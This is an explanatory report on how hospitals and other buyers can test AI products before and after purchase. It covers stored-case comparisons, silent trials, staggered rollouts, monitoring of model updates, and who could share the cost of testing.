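England has since run a much larger test of software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight products on 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London, without giving the software the human grades. Sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. False alarm rates varied far more. Of 1,000 people with no visible retinopathy, one product would have flagged 43 and another 614. A screening service that bought the second product would save much less of its graders' time.

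Kingston University's *World-first platform to evaluate AI disease detection systems demonstrates safety* announced that the algorithms had performed consistently well across ethnic groups. Sensitivity to the more serious forms of disease was largely consistent, but a single product's false positive rate could differ by as much as 44 percentage points between population subgroups, which were based on factors including age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity.

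The products took between 240 milliseconds and 45 seconds per visit, so the fastest could have processed all the visits one at a time in about 14 hours and the slowest in about 106 days. Establishing the right answers usually takes more work than running the products, but the screening programme had already done it, since its staff grade images as part of their normal work. A hospital or benefits office with reliable outcomes in its records also has much of this work done. Before a clinic can test an AI scribe, somebody has to listen to recorded visits and list what a good note should contain.

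This kind of test can fail in several ways. Seventeen of the 25 vendors invited to the English test did not take part, and those with weak products had the most reason to stay away. A buyer awarding a contract can solve this problem by requiring bidders to take the test, as Ontario did with its scribes. Old cases may also differ from current ones, and vendors may change their products before the results come out. The London images dated from 2021 and 2022, and the results came out in November 2025. Results from one country may not hold in another, which is a good reason to repeat the test elsewhere. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a comparison of four named products on images from Tanzania.

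### A silent trial

A good result on stored records may not hold once the tool receives live data. In a silent trial, the buyer connects the tool to its own systems, hides the output from staff, and compares that output with what later happens. The buyer can then count how many alerts staff would have received and check whether the tool worked equally well for different groups.

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran such a trial on a model that uses ultrasound images of babies' swollen kidneys to predict which ones have an obstruction that needs surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on images held out from its original dataset. When the hospital tried it silently on new patients between August and December 2020, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, it labelled all 523 kidneys as obstructed, although only 136 were. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman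 and colleagues, 2022) attributes the drop mainly to the image format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. The new patients were also younger, and the affected kidney was more often on the right, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51.

The researchers then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUC was about 0.91. They needed this second trial because they had used the first to make the repairs. The hospital had built the model itself, so its engineers could inspect every step. A buyer would probably have needed the vendor's help to find the fault, but could easily have noticed that the tool was flagging every kidney. If doctors had been using the model, the same fault might have exposed babies to needless tests or worried their parents.

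Silent trials of other tools have lasted about as long. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, covering 1,052 admissions, of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. The main costs are the data connection, an analyst's time and any licence fee. Approval can be simpler than for a clinical trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes software that ran silently in England's National Health Service. Because nothing changed for patients or staff, managers could approve the work as a service evaluation, and they used the results to choose the software's settings.

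Language-model tools can also run silently, drafting replies or summaries that nobody uses while reviewers check them for errors and omissions. The reviewers' own mistakes can distort the result. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the AI and a person disagreed, the person was wrong nearly half the time. A buyer should therefore have a second reviewer settle disagreements instead of counting each one against the tool.

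A silent trial may not test a tool thoroughly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples and no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the tool's output against what was clinically true at the site. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that the international project CANAIRI is working on guidance.

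A silent trial also raises an ethical problem, because the tool may correctly predict that a patient is about to deteriorate while nobody can see the warning. Hiding the warnings is defensible while the hospital doesn't know whether they are any good, but harder to justify once the evidence is in, so the trial needs an end date. The trial also can't show whether acting on the warnings would help patients, since nobody acts on them.

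### A staggered introduction

To find out whether a tool improves results, a buyer needs some staff to use it while others don't. A buyer with several sites can switch the tool on at one site at a time and compare the sites that have it with those still waiting.

Kaiser Permanente, a US organisation that runs hospitals and a health insurance plan, introduced its Advance Alert Monitor this way in northern California. Every hour, the program estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. If the risk reaches 8%, nurses at a remote centre review the patient's chart. They can then contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. Ward staff don't see the scores, which protects them from false alarms.

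Kaiser tried the program at two hospitals and then switched it on at the other 19 between August 2016 and January 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals using the program with patients who would have reached it at hospitals still waiting for it. The researchers identified the second group by calculating the scores afterwards from medical records.

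| | Program running | Not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays that reached the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Went to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Average stay of survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days |

The risk of death was 16% lower with the program (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%) after the researchers adjusted for age, severity of illness, changes over time and other factors. They estimated that the program avoided about three deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. Yet the score flagged only 49% of the patients who deteriorated at this threshold, so a buyer that looked only at sensitivity might have rejected a program that probably saved lives.

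As a check, if care had improved everywhere, the death rate should also have fallen among patients who never triggered an alert, but it hardly changed. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes a simpler before-and-after study that failed this check, because deaths fell among both the patients its model flagged and those it did not. Staff training or extra attention to deteriorating patients may therefore explain the improvement.

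Only the first three of the 19 hospitals in the Kaiser study started in random order, while practical and geographic considerations decided the order of the rest. The researchers could not identify which changes in treatment had helped, rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture, or separate the effect of the score from that of the nurses. Escobar cites an earlier study of a different automated score, which ward nurses largely ignored and which made no difference to deaths or intensive care admissions.

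The nurses were also a large part of the cost. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that Kaiser needed the equivalent of 4.2 full-time nurses per hospital to keep one on rapid-response duty around the clock. A hospital that buys a similar score but doesn't hire the nurses shouldn't expect the same benefit. Kaiser didn't have to delay the program to run the comparison, because it had too few implementation teams to start everywhere at once. Its leaders still wanted an answer quickly, so the researchers measured deaths at 30 days instead of the planned 90.

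A buyer that copies this design should randomize the order of sites, choose the main outcome in advance, and start recording it at every site before the first one starts using the tool. The sites can be wards or teams instead of hospitals. The comparison becomes unreliable if staff at the waiting sites start using the tool on their own, or if the vendor updates it halfway through, since early and late sites would then be using different products.

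The buyer also needs a rule for when to stop using the tool. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when required data are missing or when its performance falls outside limits set beforehand. For an AI scribe, a hospital could check the first 100 notes and stop if ten or more contain a potentially serious error. Under this rule, the hospital would mistakenly stop using a scribe with a true error rate of 5% about 3% of the time, and would stop using one with a rate of 15% about 94% of the time. At ten minutes a note, the check would take about 17 hours. Repeating it every week would make a mistaken stop much more likely over a year, so the hospital should decide in advance how often to check.

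### Monitoring, and when to test again

*Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment and found that their behaviour changed because the conditions around them did, even though the models and thresholds stayed the same. Outcomes were usually available within hours or days for the acute-care systems, but took weeks for diagnosis and imaging. A buyer can track some warning signs daily, such as missing data or a jump in alerts, but has to wait for outcomes to learn whether the alerts were right.

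Monitoring figures can also mislead a buyer about a tool that works. Suppose a score flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without help, and staff prevent half of those cases. Only 15 of the flagged patients then deteriorate, so the positive predictive value appears to drop from 30% to 15%. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that buyers can mistake this effect for a decline in the model. A buyer can check by rerunning the tool on cases from before staff began using it. If it does as well on those cases as it used to, the model probably hasn't got worse.

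Some changes should prompt a new test straight away. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* lists changes to a system's model, prompts, knowledge sources, interface and permissions as reasons to consider validating it again. The buyer can do so only if it knows about the changes. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, propose contract terms that would require notice when a system's behaviour changes, an approval process for updates, and a log of model versions. A buyer that finds a cluster of errors could use the log to check whether they began with an update. The researchers have not yet tried the terms in a real purchase.

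It is unclear how many buyers run any of these tests. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

### When the model changes faster than the test

Vendors replace some frontier models after only a few months. If a vendor updates its model every three months, a buyer that needs three and a half months to collect 246 cases will always finish testing a version after the vendor has replaced it. At a prevalence of 1%, the test would take two years and span about eight versions.

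Contract terms can help, but only a little. Under the new US federal clause, vendors are to make reasonable efforts to run the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days. In that time, a hospital with 1,000 patients a month would see about 70 cases if 7% of patients had the condition, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about nine points. If only 1% had it, the hospital would see ten cases, and the margin would be about 25 points.

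Stored cases solve much of this problem. Once the buyer has collected 246 cases with known outcomes, it can run each new version on them in hours or days. The set also needs patients without the condition, or the buyer won't notice an increase in false alarms. The buyer can also reuse the pass mark, scoring method and data connection.

Testing both versions on the same cases also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the new version misses 20 cases that the old one caught and catches five that the old one missed. Sensitivity has fallen by only six points, but if the two versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about once in 250 tests. If the versions were tested on two separate samples of 246 patients, a six-point drop could easily be due to chance.

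Other parts of the work have to be redone for each new version, because it may need a different alert threshold and staff may check its output more or less carefully than before. For a scribe, the buyer can reuse the recordings and the lists of facts, but someone has to read the new notes. The buyer also has to keep the cases away from the vendor, which could otherwise tune its product to them, and add recent ones to keep the set current.

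### Who could share the work

Several kinds of organisation could spread the cost of a test across the buyers who would use its result.

Commercial laboratories already test some products. SAIC, a US government contractor, tests face recognition and other biometric systems, including at a Maryland facility sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security. SAIC's *From Years to Months* says its laboratory uses data kept from vendors, and that testing during a purchase can otherwise take years. It gives no price or typical completion time. If the agency buying the product pays for the test, the laboratory avoids the conflict of interest created when vendors hire their own assessors. But *From Years to Months* is an advertisement, and SAIC also markets technology for border agencies, so an agency should ask whether the laboratory has any stake in the products it tests.

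Public test services have the best record. NIST has compared face-matching algorithms since 2000 and publishes the results. The English eye-screening platform received money from the health service and a charity, and its researchers hope it will lead to a central NHS system for hosting approved algorithms. Vendors can decline to take part in either. The people who run such services may also have their own reasons to favour them. Several researchers who worked on the English test also signed the article by Cleland and colleagues that calls for more tests like it. Two of the article's authors have received fees from companies that make drugs or eye-imaging equipment.

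Large hospital systems could test AI products for smaller ones. UPMC has built a platform called Ahavi for testing them on patient records with the names removed. Ahavi belongs to the part of UPMC that also invests in and commercialises health technology, so UPMC could be testing a competitor of a company it partly owns.

Some buyers have formed coalitions, but the GovAI Coalition mainly shares vendor questions and contract terms, not test results. Sharing cases would help small members most. If 7% of eligible patients are true cases, a hospital with 100 eligible patients a month would need almost three years to collect 246 true cases, while ten such hospitals together would need three and a half months. The hospitals should still look at each site's results separately, and they may hesitate to publish a bad result about a product they have already bought.

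Insurers have a financial reason to care whether a tool works, and they could require a test before covering harm from it. None of the tests described above was run to meet such a requirement. The nearest example is Kaiser, whose insurance plan pays for patients' care and so gains when they avoid intensive care. An ordinary liability insurer has a weaker incentive, because it pays only when someone makes a claim. It would lose nothing if a score failed to flag a struggling student and no one noticed, so the test it required might leave out errors that victims never discover.

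### What a small buyer can do

A small buyer usually can't run a staggered introduction, and a silent trial may take too long. Its best option is to choose two or three products, using a public comparison if one exists, and run each on a small set of its own past cases before signing. For a risk score, 30 true cases and a pass mark are enough to reject a very poor product. If 7% of patients are true cases, a hospital that sees 100 patients a month would find 30 in a little over four months of records. If only 1% are, it would need two and a half years of records and would do better to share cases with similar hospitals.

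A clinic choosing an AI scribe could record 50 visits with the patients' permission and compare each draft with its recording. That would take one person about eight hours. Even if no draft contained a serious error, the true rate of drafts with serious errors could still be almost 6%, so the doctors would have to keep checking every note. But the clinic would learn how well the scribe works with its patients' accents and noisy rooms, and it could reuse the recordings when the vendor changed the model.

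Some vendors won't let a buyer run even these tests. Executives in the UPMC and KLAS survey said that AI is hard to test when it is part of a larger platform or when they can't easily run it on their own data. A small buyer has little power to change a vendor's terms, but it can ask for a trial period with the feature hidden from staff, or leave the feature off until a larger customer has published results.
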